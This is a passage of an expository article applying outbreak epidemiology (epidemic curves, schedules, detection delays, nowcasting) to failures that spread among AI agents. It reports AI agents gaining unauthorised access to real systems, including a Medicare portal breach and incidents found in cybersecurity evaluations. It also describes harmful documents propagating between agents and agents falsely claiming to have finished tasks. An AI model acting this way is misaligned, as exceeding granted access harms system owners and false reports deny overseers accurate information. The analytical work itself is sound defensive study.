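Some documents stayed infectious long after they were written. One that an assistant wrote at step 5 directly infected 14 other assistants over the next 41 steps. On a curve, those cases would look like failures caused by a broken tool that nobody had repaired. In another run, the spread from one planted document stopped at step 11 and resumed at step 34, when the document infected five more assistants. An operator who saw only those cases might have declared the outbreak over at step 30, or blamed the later cases on a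 new cause.

### One post, many readers

Transmission can also produce a single sharp peak. Suppose an agent posts a harmful workaround on a shared board at 10:00. Within a minute 400 agents read it, and most use it 15 to 25 minutes later. The curve shows one early case and then a spike at about 10:20. If the same 400 agents had loaded a faulty prompt at 10:00 and taken as long to fail, the spike would be identical.

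In the renewal equation, this is an outbreak with one initial case and an R of 400 for that case. The next generation's curve is 400 × g(t), a scaled copy of the distribution of generation intervals, just as a shared trigger that reaches everyone at once produces a scaled copy of the distribution of incubation periods. No statistical test on the shape of the spike can separate the two, and Hirayama's formula would give the same exposure time for both. The shape of the surge of cases on 11 July 2026, among OpenAI agents that shared a message board, therefore can't show whether the cases came from one agent or from a shared trigger.

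A case that appears well before the others may be their source. In a CDC exercise on a hepatitis A outbreak with 17 cases, the first case falls almost three weeks before the others. That gap is about one incubation period, so the first patient could have infected the rest. An early case is less reliable evidence of transmission between agents. When agents share a trigger, one will sometimes fail well before the others because it reached the difficult step first. The agent that wrote the post may also be missing from the curve, if describing the workaround does not meet the case definition.

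If almost every agent at risk reads a broadcast post in the first minute, hardly any are left for a second generation, and the outbreak has a single peak. If agents read the post at different times over a day, the same transmission produces a low, wide curve.

### The Skagit County choir

The best-known human example is a choir in Skagit County, Washington. On 10 March 2020, 61 of its 122 members met for a two-and-a-half-hour rehearsal. One had had cold-like symptoms since 7 March and later tested positive for the coronavirus. Hamner, Dubbel and colleagues (2020), in the CDC report *High SARS-CoV-2 Attack Rate Following Exposure at a Choir Practice*, found that 52 of the other 60 fell ill. Tests confirmed 32 of these cases, and the investigators classed the other 20 as probable. Three people went to hospital and two died.

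Of the 53 patients, including the member with the cold, 49 fell ill between 11 and 15 March. The median delay after the rehearsal was three days. The investigators concluded from this clustering that a point-source exposure was likely, although the source they had in mind was a person. If that member infected the other 52 patients, person-to-person transmission produced a curve with a single peak.

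The choir had also met on 3 March, so the investigators compared attendance on the two dates. One of the 21 members who came only on 3 March fell ill, compared with two of the three who came only on 10 March. The odds of illness were 125.7 times higher for people who attended on 10 March than for those who did not. The equivalent figure for 3 March was 17.0, but most people who attended on 10 March had also attended on 3 March, which is enough to explain a high figure for that date.

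Axon, Dingwall and colleagues (2022), in *The Skagit County Choir Covid-19 Outbreak*, call a single source "vanishingly unlikely". They compare the choir's curve with an estimated incubation period with a mean of 6.4 days and a standard deviation of 2.3 days. Under the distribution they use, only about 7% of people who caught the virus at the rehearsal would have fallen ill within three days, but at least half of the choir's patients did. They conclude that most of the patients caught the virus two to four days before the rehearsal, in several places and from different people.

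The early onsets are a difficulty because ten members fell ill on 11 or 12 March, and Hamner and colleagues say these people could have caught the virus earlier and been infectious at the rehearsal. But three of the 61 members who stayed away on 10 March developed symptoms, compared with 53 of the 61 who came, and separate infections around the county don't explain that difference. Most of the transmission probably took place at the rehearsal, possibly from more than one person.

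Singers may also fall ill unusually soon after infection. *Meta‐Analysis of COVID‐19 Cluster Events Suggestive of Long‐Distance Airborne Transmission/Inhalation* covers 12 outbreaks with a median incubation period of 5.0 days. It finds shorter periods after choral singing and indoor sports, and suggests deep breathing as a reason. This support is only modest because one of the two choral outbreaks is Skagit County itself, where the short incubation periods depend on the assumption that people caught the virus at the rehearsal.

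Attendance also showed the date of exposure for a Berlin choir of 96, which rehearsed on 2, 7 and 9 March 2020. *Analysis of two choir outbreaks acting in concert* reports 65 laboratory-confirmed infections. All but one of the infected members attended the rehearsal on 9 March. The exception lived with another choir member and could have caught the virus at home, one generation after the rehearsal. Six of the infected members had attended only the 9 March rehearsal, and none had attended only one of the earlier rehearsals.

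## How schedules and batch launches create or hide waves

Members of the Berlin choir had few chances to infect one another outside rehearsals, so the rehearsal dates limited when the virus could spread. Many agents are also active only at certain times, when an operator or a timer starts them. Between runs, they can't read a harmful document or act on it. The timing of their runs therefore affects the epidemic curve, whatever caused the failures.

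### Agents that wake every 30 minutes

Suppose that 28 agents all run on the hour and the half hour. Each time, they read whatever is new, act on it and stay idle until the next run. At 10:07 someone puts a harmful document in a folder that all of them read, and all 28 fail at 10:30. A document posted at 10:01 or 10:29 would have produced the same spike.

Now suppose the document reaches only four of the agents. They fail at 10:30, and each sends the harmful instruction to two others during that run. Those eight read it on their next run, at 11:00, and pass it on to 16 more, which fail at 11:30.

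A broken tool can produce the growing waves of a propagated outbreak without any transmission between agents. If an operator starts 4 agents at 10:10, 8 at 10:40 and 16 at 11:10, and each agent first calls the tool after 20 minutes, the agents fail in waves of 4, 8 and 16 at 10:30, 11:00 and 11:30.

| Cause | Cases at 10:30 | Cases at 11:00 | Cases at 11:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document that all 28 agents read | 28 | 0 | 0 |
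| A chain from agent to agent | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| A broken tool and three launches | 4 | 8 | 16 |

An analyst who assumed transmission would calculate an R of 2 for each of the last two rows, even though the agents in the last row never affected one another.

Even in the chain, the 30-minute spacing comes from the timer that wakes the agents. Whether an agent takes two minutes or 25 to write its message, the next case occurs half an hour after its own failure. If it takes 35 minutes, the message misses a wake-up and the next case occurs after an hour. If agents woke every ten minutes instead, a chain of fast writers would spread the failure three times as fast with the same R. Regular spacing may therefore reflect the wake-up schedule rather than the speed of transmission.

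The width of the waves also doesn't reliably show whether a failure spread between agents or came from separate launches. Waves of transmission normally widen with each generation because the delay before passing on the failure varies between agents. But when all agents wait for the same wake-up time, those differences are removed at every step, and the waves stay as narrow as those from separate launches.

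### Batch launches

When agents start in batches and then encounter a shared trigger, the curve of failure onsets has the same shape as the curve of agent starts, but later and more spread out. If the operator launches bigger batches as the day goes on, as in a staged rollout, the waves of failures also grow.

Waves from separate launches merge under the same rule as generations of transmission. If the delay from start to failure has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, launches 30 minutes apart produce a single hump, while launches an hour apart produce separate peaks. Batch launches can also hide real generations of spread, because cases from a later launch may fill the gaps between generations.

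### Timed jobs

A scheduled job starts an agent at fixed times, such as every hour. If 80 agents run hourly and a faulty tool causes half of the agents that haven't yet failed to fail at each run, the first three runs produce 40, 20 and 10 new cases. These evenly spaced, shrinking waves look like the end of a propagated outbreak, even though the same faulty tool caused every failure.

In Claude Code, Anthropic delays timed jobs by different amounts so that they don't all call its servers at once. A recurring task can be delayed by up to half the interval between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes. If the runs are evenly spaced, the task's delay is the same each time. A hundred agents with hourly jobs due at 09:00 could therefore start anywhere between 09:00 and 09:30. A fault that struck at the start of the job would produce half an hour of failures followed by half an hour without any, even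 though each agent ran exactly an hour apart.

Anthropic has changed this rule since March 2026. *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post from that month, describes a maximum delay of 10% of the period, capped at 15 minutes. Under the old rule, the same hundred jobs would have started within six minutes. An analyst who compared an outbreak under the old rule with one under the new rule could find waves five times as wide under the new rule, even if the failure itself was the same.

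The delay doesn't apply to tasks that run every five minutes, so agents on that schedule start almost together. One-off tasks due on the hour or half hour run up to 90 seconds early. An agent due at 10:30 might start at 10:28:30, before someone posts a harmful document at 10:29. An analyst who relied on the planned time would wrongly assume the document was there when the agent started.

Claude can also choose how long to wait, from one minute to one hour. It waits less while a software build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. A troubled build could therefore make the agents watching it wake more often and give each more chances to fail. Their failures would cluster around the build without any agent affecting another.

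Other scheduling rules can make agents run at the same time or keep them from running. If a task comes due while Claude is busy, it runs once when Claude is free, no matter how many runs it missed. When a shared service hangs and then recovers, many agents could therefore start their overdue tasks together. In Anthropic's desktop app, local tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake, so failures may follow office hours. Cloud tasks run regardless, and an event on the code-hosting site GitHub can start them, so a single event could start many agents at once.

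### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a periodic wake-up at which an agent checks whether it has anything to do. In the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, the default interval is 30 minutes, or one hour for agents that connect to Anthropic's models with an OAuth or token login. These defaults could split one exposure into two waves of failures. If both intervals are counted from the hour, a document posted at 10:07 reaches the half-hourly agents at 10:30 and the hourly ones at 11:00. An investigator could then mistake the later failures for a second generation, spread by the first.

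OpenClaw users can also restrict heartbeats to certain hours, such as 09:00 to 22:00 in one of the documentation's examples. If an agent posts a harmful file at 22:05, agents with those settings won't read it at a heartbeat until the next morning. The curve then has a gap of about 11 hours, which an analyst might mistake for a long incubation period or the end of the outbreak.

Heavy workloads make heartbeats less regular. OpenClaw skips a heartbeat when the main queue is busy and retries it later, and a newer version of its documentation also describes an option to wait for an agent's helpers to finish. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in the company's Hermes Agent, which wakes only once the interval has passed and the session is idle. By contrast, a single manual wake-up in OpenClaw immediately runs the heartbeat of every agent that has one configured.

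Agents with the same interval don't necessarily wake together, because they may have started at different times. Suppose their 30-minute heartbeats are spread evenly over the half hour. An agent that receives a harmful message then waits between 0 and 30 minutes to read it, with a mean of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of 8.7. Even the first two waves blend into each other under the merging rule for generations. The average generation interval is half as long as when all agents woke together, so the failure spreads twice as fast. An operator who staggers heartbeats to even out the load may therefore speed up an outbreak and remove the waves that would have made it visible.

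### Rate limits and retries

A rate limit caps how many requests a service accepts in a given time. Suppose 600 agents try to send a forbidden request at 10:00, the service accepts 100 requests every ten minutes, and the case definition counts only accepted requests. The log then shows 100 new cases every ten minutes for an hour. This plateau is the usual sign of a continuous source, even though the failures occurred in a single burst.

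Retries can turn the same burst into waves. If every rejected agent waits one minute before its first retry, then two, four and eight minutes before the next ones, the retries come 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes after the first rejection. The gaps double each time, whereas generations of transmission tend to be evenly spaced. The pattern is less clear when programs add a random element to each wait.

Manual restarts disrupt the schedule further. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) scheduled its agents to run every 20 minutes for a week and got about 400 sessions from each, compared with the 504 an unbroken schedule would have given. When sessions hit rate limits or server capacity ran short, the researchers restarted them by hand, occasionally at a higher or lower frequency. Dating onsets from the planned 20-minute schedule would therefore have put some of them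 at the wrong time.

### Run budgets and mass termination

Many operators give each agent a fixed budget of time, steps or computing. End-of-task failures, such as false claims to have finished, cluster when the budget runs out. If every agent gets an hour, each batch launch produces a separate peak in these failures an hour later.

A budget also cuts off slow failures. In the earlier lognormal example, a trigger reached 1,000 agents at 09:00 and the median delay was two hours. If every agent had stopped at noon, 159 of the cases would never have occurred. The median onset would have moved only from 11:00 to about 10:51. But Hirayama's formula uses the long right-hand tail to date the exposure, and the budget removes that tail, so the formula would have put the exposure at about 06:25, more than two and a half hours too early.

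Recurring tasks in Claude Code expire after seven days, so if an operator sets up a group of them on a Monday, they all stop the following Monday. If the tasks had been failing, the failures would stop too, and an analyst might credit a weekend repair that had no effect.

Shutting down every agent at once ends the curve even more abruptly and makes the outbreak seem to have run out of susceptible agents. Agents that had taken up a harmful instruction but not yet acted on it never become cases. When an operator restarts all the agents together, any trigger still in place produces a new wave, which can look like reinfection.

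### Checking for the effects of a schedule

A phase plot arranges onsets by the time since the agent last woke. With a 30-minute heartbeat that fires on the hour and half hour, onsets at 10:31 and 11:02 have phases of one and two minutes. If the schedule had no effect, about a sixth of onsets would fall in the first five minutes after a wake-up. If nearly all of them do, the schedule is setting the timing.

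Agents that all read the same document and agents that infect one another in a chain can both fail just after waking, so the plot does not identify the cause. The analyst also needs the actual wake-up times, because Claude Code adds delays that would scatter the onsets of perfectly regular agents across half an hour on a plot of planned times. If the analyst tries many possible intervals, one may fit by chance.

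Plotting cases by agent age, the time from an agent's start to its failure, can help distinguish waves created by launches from waves created by spread between agents. In the example with three launches, every agent failed 20 minutes after it started, so this plot merges the three waves into one. If the 28 agents in the chain had all started at 09:00, their waves would remain separate at 90, 120 and 150 minutes. But the plot can mislead if an agent posts a harmful message on a shared board and every new agent reads it on starting, because those failures will also occur at similar ages. Dividing cases by the number of agents at risk helps when batches differ in size, but it has the same weakness.

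A third check uses agents with staggered wake-ups. If their cases still form waves, a common wake-up time can't be the reason. If the waves disappear, transmission is still possible, because staggering also merges the generations of a real chain. The length of the outbreak is then more informative. If agents wake every 30 minutes and fail as soon as they read a document, one available to all of them from 10:07 can cause cases only until 10:37, while a chain can continue for hours. Later launches could also prolong the outbreak, so the analyst still has to check the agents' start times.

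Agents that happen to have staggered schedules may also differ in their software or their tasks. Operators can avoid that problem by assigning wake-up times at random.

### The Moltbook timing study

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Some posts went viral because agents claimed to be conscious or announced a new religion. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used posting schedules to investigate whether the agents had produced this material on their own or people had prompted them to post it.

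Li assumed that Moltbook agents woke at regular intervals of four hours or more. An agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person's prompts would interrupt the rhythm. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give a value above 1.

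The calculation left out comments because agents can reply to a mention without waiting for a heartbeat. It also required at least five posts per agent, so it covered only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

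Li did not know the true status of any agent, and neither post content nor owners' account characteristics were associated with the timing classes. The main test was therefore a shutdown after a security breach, when Moltbook reset every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were classed as irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that human-operated agents returned first.

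This evidence has several problems. The paper elsewhere puts the overall share of irregular agents at 54.8%, which makes the difference much smaller. It also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it. It attributes this rise to heartbeat-driven agents resuming first because they needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the other explanation. If every agent needed a new login, an early return shows that the owner was paying attention but doesn't show that the owner wrote the posts.

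Even the dates of the outage are doubtful. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. Li also counts 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, in the middle of that period, and Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, quotes Moltbook posts from 1 and 2 February. Li relied heavily on AI tools and finished the study in under three weeks, and acknowledges that errors may remain as a result.

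### Where the viral topics began

For each of six viral topics, Li searched for the earliest post or comment with matching keywords and looked up its author's timing class. Li also compared how common each topic was before the breach and after the restart.

| Topic | First author's timing | Fall in prevalence | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
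| "Crustafarianism", a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Unclear | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

Moltbook's instructions to agents included the phrase "my human", which supports the fifth verdict. The case for human seeding is weaker. A topic counted as human-seeded if its first author was irregular or if its prevalence fell by more than half. But interest in a topic can fade without any change in human prompting, and the mix of agents on the site changed after the restart.

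None of the six topics began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is also weak evidence, because only four of the first authors had a timing class. Four authors picked at random from the classified agents would include none from the autonomous group about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

### Irregular agents without human prompting

Lewis accepts that very regular posting is strong evidence of automation but argues that irregular posting does not prove a person is involved. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, retry after hitting a rate limit, or stop posting because its owner's laptop is off. It may also wake on time and choose not to post.

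That last possibility alone can change an agent's classification. If an agent posts at a share p of its wake-ups, chosen at random, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time has a value of 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group. It would have to post at more than 75% of its wake-ups to be classified as autonomous.

Restricting posts to daytime hours has a larger effect. Suppose an agent posts every 30 minutes between 09:00 and 22:00, the hours in OpenClaw's example. It follows the same schedule every day and nobody prompts it, but the nightly gap of 11.5 hours raises its coefficient to about 2.3, well into the human-influenced group.

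*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examined 40 days of Moltbook activity. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end, 99 acted at irregular intervals, with a coefficient of variation of at least 0.7. They were also plainly automated, since more than a quarter of the intervals between their actions lasted less than a second. The agents acted in rapid bursts and then went idle. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and makes five comments within a few seconds has a coefficient of about 2, even though its schedule is regular. The study's figures combine posts and comments, so they don't directly refute a method based on posts alone.

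Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe agents checking Moltbook every 30 minutes rather than every four hours, and identify six changes to the site's instructions during the 40 days. After a March redesign of the heartbeat instructions, the number of daily posts halved. A change in the instructions can thus alter the activity of thousands of agents at once, which could also change the curve of their failures.

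The Moltbook data also contain a regular delay between accounts that could pass for a generation interval. Li found four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments in the first part of the study. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to a script that posted from each account in turn, although the comments were too varied to show clearly that one operator ran all four. If each account's comment had counted as a case, an analyst could have mistaken the script's 12-second gaps for the time one agent took to set off the next.

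## How late detection and uncertain timestamps blur the curve

Moltbook recorded when each post appeared, so Li could use the actual posting times. Many agent failures are discovered only weeks or months after they happen, and the date in an incident report may be the date of discovery. A curve drawn from such dates shows when people found the failures.

Each case has four times: exposure, onset, detection and report. Detection is when a monitor or a person records the case, and report is when whoever found it tells someone else, such as the owner of a damaged system. The detection delay runs from onset to detection, and the reporting delay from detection to report.

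### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal (onset) | 19 June, about 4–5am |
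| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach (detection) | by 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia (report) | 10 September, 2.42am |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September, 2.12pm |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September |

The detection delay was at most 54 days, and the reporting delay was at least 29 days. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. A curve plotted by date of report places this June case in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, even though the case came first.

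Exposure is harder to date because investigators would first have to decide what the cause was. Exposure came when the agent received the task if the task itself was the cause, or at the first refusal if the cause was a blocked request. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute, so a case definition that counts attempts would make the onset earlier.

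Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the first access to 18 June rather than 19 June. Both dates can be right, since 4am on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in San Francisco. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September Canberra time, which was 9 September in San Francisco. The interval was just under 83 days, so the 84-day figure seems to combine an American start date with an Australian end date.

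An error of one day hardly matters on a curve that spans 83 days, but mixed time zones can badly distort a curve with hourly bars. If half the logs in a deployment use Australian Eastern Standard Time and half use Coordinated Universal Time, a single burst of failures appears as two bursts ten hours apart, which an analyst could mistake for two generations of spread.

### Waves seen through a delay

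A curve by detection date is the onset curve convolved with the detection delay. The calculation is the same as for a shared trigger, with onsets in place of exposures and detection delays in place of incubation periods. The average delay moves the whole curve to the right. The variation in the delay flattens it, because cases from the top of a wave arrive together with cases from the trough before or after it. If onsets rise and fall in a smooth wave of period T, and the delays are normally distributed with standard deviation d, the detection curve keeps this fraction of the wave's height:

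exp(−2π²d²/T²)

In a hypothetical outbreak, the number of new cases per ten minutes averages 100 and swings between 20 and 180 once an hour.

| Standard deviation of the delay | Height kept | Range of the detection curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 20 to 180 |
| 6 minutes (T/10) | 82% | 34 to 166 |
| 15 minutes (T/4) | 29% | 77 to 123 |
| 30 minutes (T/2) | 0.7% | 99 to 101 |

A count of 100 typically varies by about 10 through chance alone, so nobody could see the waves in the last row. The same arithmetic gives the merging rule for generations, whose waves disappear once their standard deviation reaches half the distance between them.

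Detection delay blurs the curve only when it varies between failures. The waves keep their shape if a monitor detects every failure exactly two days late, but an hourly wave disappears if it detects half the failures immediately and the other half after 30 minutes.

The formula overstates the blurring for some lopsided delays. If an undetected failure has the same chance of discovery in every minute, however old it is, the delays follow an exponential distribution. The fraction of the wave's height that remains is then 1 ÷ √(1 + (2πd/T)²), which gives 54% at d = T/4 and 30% at d = T/2. Many failures are detected quickly under this distribution, which preserves part of the wave.

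Detection can also add waves to the curve. Services Australia found OpenAI's email in a daily sweep of its inbox. Even if tip-offs arrived steadily around the clock, a curve plotted by when they were read would show one cluster a day.

### Cases missing from the end of the curve

Late detection can make a steady outbreak seem to be fading. Suppose failures occur at 100 an hour all morning, and the monitor finds 40% of them by the end of the hour in which they occur, 70% one hour later, 90% two hours later and all of them three hours later. An onset curve drawn at noon will show 100, 90, 70 and 40 cases in its last four bars. If the operator restarted a server at nine, the restart will seem to have worked.

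A case enters the data only after someone detects it, so recent cases with long delays are missing. This is called right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The estimated average incubation period was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. A 10-day quarantine appeared long enough to cover 99% of cases based on the uncorrected estimate, but the corrected estimate raised the required length to 14 days.

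Growth also distorts estimates of the detection delay. If failures double every hour, and the monitor finds half of them after one hour and half after three, the true average delay is two hours. But failures from one hour ago are four times as numerous as those from three hours ago, so 80% of the detections in any hour have the one-hour delay. The average delay among that hour's detections is then 1.4 hours. If failures halved every hour instead, it would be 2.6 hours. Charniga and colleagues call this dynamical bias. They recommend grouping cases by the earlier event, here the onset, and correcting for truncation. Correcting for both truncation and dynamical bias overestimates the delay.

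Unlike truncated cases, which turn up if the operator waits, some failures never become visible because the run ends first. If 100 agents load a faulty prompt at 09:00, 20 might fail in the first hour and another 40 finish their tasks at 10:00 without failing. Of the 40 still running, 10 fail by 11:00. The raw count is 30 failures in 100, but the 40 agents that finished at 10:00 had no chance to fail in the second hour.

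Statisticians call these agents right-censored because their exposure was recorded but observation stopped before any onset. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Charniga and colleagues mention for such data, calculates the risk separately for each period. In the first hour, 80% of agents avoided failure, and in the second, 75% of those still running did. Multiplying these rates gives 60%, so about 40% would have failed by 11:00 if all the agents had kept running. The method assumes that the agents that stopped were as likely to fail as the rest, which would be wrong if they had easier tasks.

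Operators often have an advantage over hospitals here because their logs can include every agent that received the prompt. They lose this advantage if they analyse only the agents that failed, because dropping the censored runs (those with no failure observed yet) has the same effect as truncation.

### A silent gap in a hospital outbreak

In 2011 a strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* spread through the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The strain resisted carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics, leaving few treatments. *Tracking a Hospital Outbreak of Carbapenem-Resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae with Whole-Genome Sequencing* (Snitkin, Zelazny and colleagues, 2012) reports that the outbreak affected 18 patients, 11 of whom died. *mSphere of Influence* (Babiker, 2021) attributes six deaths to the outbreak.

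The hospital knew that the first patient carried the bacterium and, according to HealthDay, isolated the patient immediately. Staff found the other cases only after that patient had gone home, the first about three weeks later. The curve had one case, a gap and then the rest of the outbreak. Based on the dates alone, isolation seemed to have worked, and a later patient could have brought in the bacterium independently.

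But the bacteria's genomes showed that the outbreak came from three separate transmissions from the first patient, as Healio's *Genetics track origin of K. pneumoniae outbreak* (2012) reports. Bacteria acquire small mutations as they multiply, so patients whose bacteria share the same rare mutations probably belong to the same chain of transmission. Babiker credits the work with drawing early attention to how an outbreak can continue unseen, both in patients who carry the bacterium without symptoms and in the hospital environment, where it can survive.

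A silent carrier has a time of exposure but no onset. Screening can find such carriers, just as an operator can search agents' saved memories for a harmful instruction they haven't yet acted on. These carriers belong on a separate curve because the date of a swab or memory search is a detection date. Adding them to the onset curve would put a spike on the screening day.

### Searches that change the curve

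A review at Anthropic produced such a spike. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations two days later, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest to April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

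The three incidents made up six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. If each run counts as a case, the detection curve shows six cases in two days, immediately after OpenAI's announcement. That announcement prompted the search, but at least some of the failures were already three months old.

The first search also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which was earlier than the other three and moved the start of the onset curve back by about three months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Searching the whole period in the same way makes it easier to compare early months with later ones.

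OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review too, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) starts the account of that discovery with the Hugging Face incident. When the incidents are ordered by detection date, the problem seems to begin at Hugging Face in July and then appear at Anthropic and in Australia. But incidents from January, April and June all began before the Hugging Face attack. One discovery led to others, though the dates are no evidence that one failure caused another.

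Alerts can have the same effect within a single company. Imagine 2,000 agents a day, of which 100 always fail. The operator reviews 100 randomly chosen logs on Monday, finds five failures, and doubles the number of reviews each day:

| Day | Logs reviewed | Failures found | Share of reviewed logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Tuesday | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Wednesday | 400 | 20 | 5% |
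| Thursday | 800 | 40 | 5% |

If the number of logs reviewed doubles every day and the share containing failures stays constant, detected failures also double every day, as they would if failures were spreading with an R of 2 and a generation interval of one day. The constant share shows that failures have not become more common. But the share can mislead when reviewers start with the most suspicious logs, because it then falls as they work through the rest, even if failures are becoming more common.

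### Uncertain onset times

Even a careful search of the logs may give only a time window for each onset. If a server saves events in ten-minute batches, the logs may show only that an agent loaded a faulty prompt between 09:00 and 09:10 and failed between 09:20 and 09:30. The incubation period could then be anywhere from 10 to 30 minutes. Epidemiologists call this double interval censoring, because both ends of the delay are uncertain.

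Charniga and colleagues recommend treating the two exact times as unknowns within their windows and finding the delay distribution that best fits all the cases together, with a correction for truncation in the same calculation. They advise against using the midpoints, 09:05 and 09:25, to record a delay of 20 minutes, because this can bias the result. Every agent with the same two windows would get the same delay, although their real delays could differ by up to 20 minutes.

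The method starts by assuming that every moment in a window is equally likely, which works less well in a fast outbreak. If failures double every ten minutes, about 59% of those in a ten-minute window fall in its second half. Charniga and colleagues report that rapid growth combined with long delays makes the estimates less accurate.

No calculation can recover waves shorter than the windows. If logs record only the hour of each failure, an outbreak with one wave an hour produces equal bars from start to finish. Investigators may be able to narrow the windows with other records, as Wijk and colleagues had to do to reconstruct timestamps for the Hugging Face incident.

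### Nowcasting

Nowcasting estimates how many recent cases have occurred, including those that nobody has found yet. The first step is to estimate the delay distribution, with each observed delay weighted as follows:

probability of this delay ÷ probability of any delay short enough to be in the data

In the noon example, the monitor finds 40% of failures in the first hour and 30% in the second. For failures that occurred between 10:00 and 11:00, the data at noon can include only those detections. First-hour detections therefore make up 57% (40 ÷ 70) of the visible cases, and an analyst who ignored the failures not yet detected would overestimate how quickly the monitor works.

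The second step divides each recent bar by the share of its cases that should be visible by now. The last four bars become 100 ÷ 1, 90 ÷ 0.9, 70 ÷ 0.7 and 40 ÷ 0.4, which all equal 100, so the apparent decline disappears.

The newest bars are the least certain because fewer of their cases have been detected. If 40% of cases are visible, a count of 40 gives an estimate of 100. That count typically varies by about 6, so the estimate varies by about 16. If only 5% were visible, the estimate would be based on about five cases and vary by about 45.

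A nowcast also depends on detection delays staying the same. If an alert makes the operator search harder, the monitor might find 80% of failures in the first hour instead of the usual 40%. The last bar would then show 80 of 100 failures, and dividing by the old share of 0.4 would give an estimate of 200, twice the true number. Nowcasts are therefore more likely to be wrong just after an alarming discovery, when operators most want them.

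### Back-projection

An analyst can estimate an onset curve from detection dates by moving every case back by the average delay. This corrects the curve's timing but leaves it just as blurred. *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models* describes the same shortcut for estimating infections from symptom onsets, along with a preferred method that uses the whole delay distribution.

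The fuller method, back-projection, comes from research on HIV. Infection often precedes an AIDS diagnosis by years, so health authorities knew about the diagnoses but not the infections behind them. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* credits Brookmeyer and colleagues with the first version, which includes a separate category for infected people not yet diagnosed. In 1991, Becker, Watson and Carlin published a version that smooths the curve while estimating it.

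A common way to do the calculation is to guess an onset curve and refine it in rounds. Suppose a faulty tool was in service only from 09:00 to 11:00, and the monitor detects half of all failures in the hour they occur and half in the next. It detects 40 failures in the first hour, 50 in the second and 10 in the third.

The analyst starts by guessing 50 failures in each of the two hours of service. The 40 early detections must come from the first hour and the 10 late ones from the second. The 50 in the middle could come from either, so the analyst splits them in proportion to the current guess, 25 and 25. That gives a new guess of 65 and 35. The next round splits the middle 50 in the ratio 65 to 35, and so on:

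| Round | Failures 09:00–10:00 | Failures 10:00–11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 65 | 35 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 76.3 | 23.8 |
| After many rounds | 80 | 20 |

The final answer reproduces the detections exactly: 40, then 40 + 10, then 10.

To estimate when exposure occurred, an analyst also has to correct for the incubation period. *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* does this for Hong Kong by combining the incubation period with the delay from onset to report. The combined delay varies more than either part, so it obscures more of the exposure curve's shape.

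Incomplete detection adds another unknown. *Back-projection improves inference from sparsely sampled genomic surveillance data* models the chance that a case enters the data, because laboratories sequence the virus from only some infected people. For agents, back-projection can estimate when the detected failures began, but the total number of failures also depends on how many the monitor misses.

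### How back-projection can invent waves

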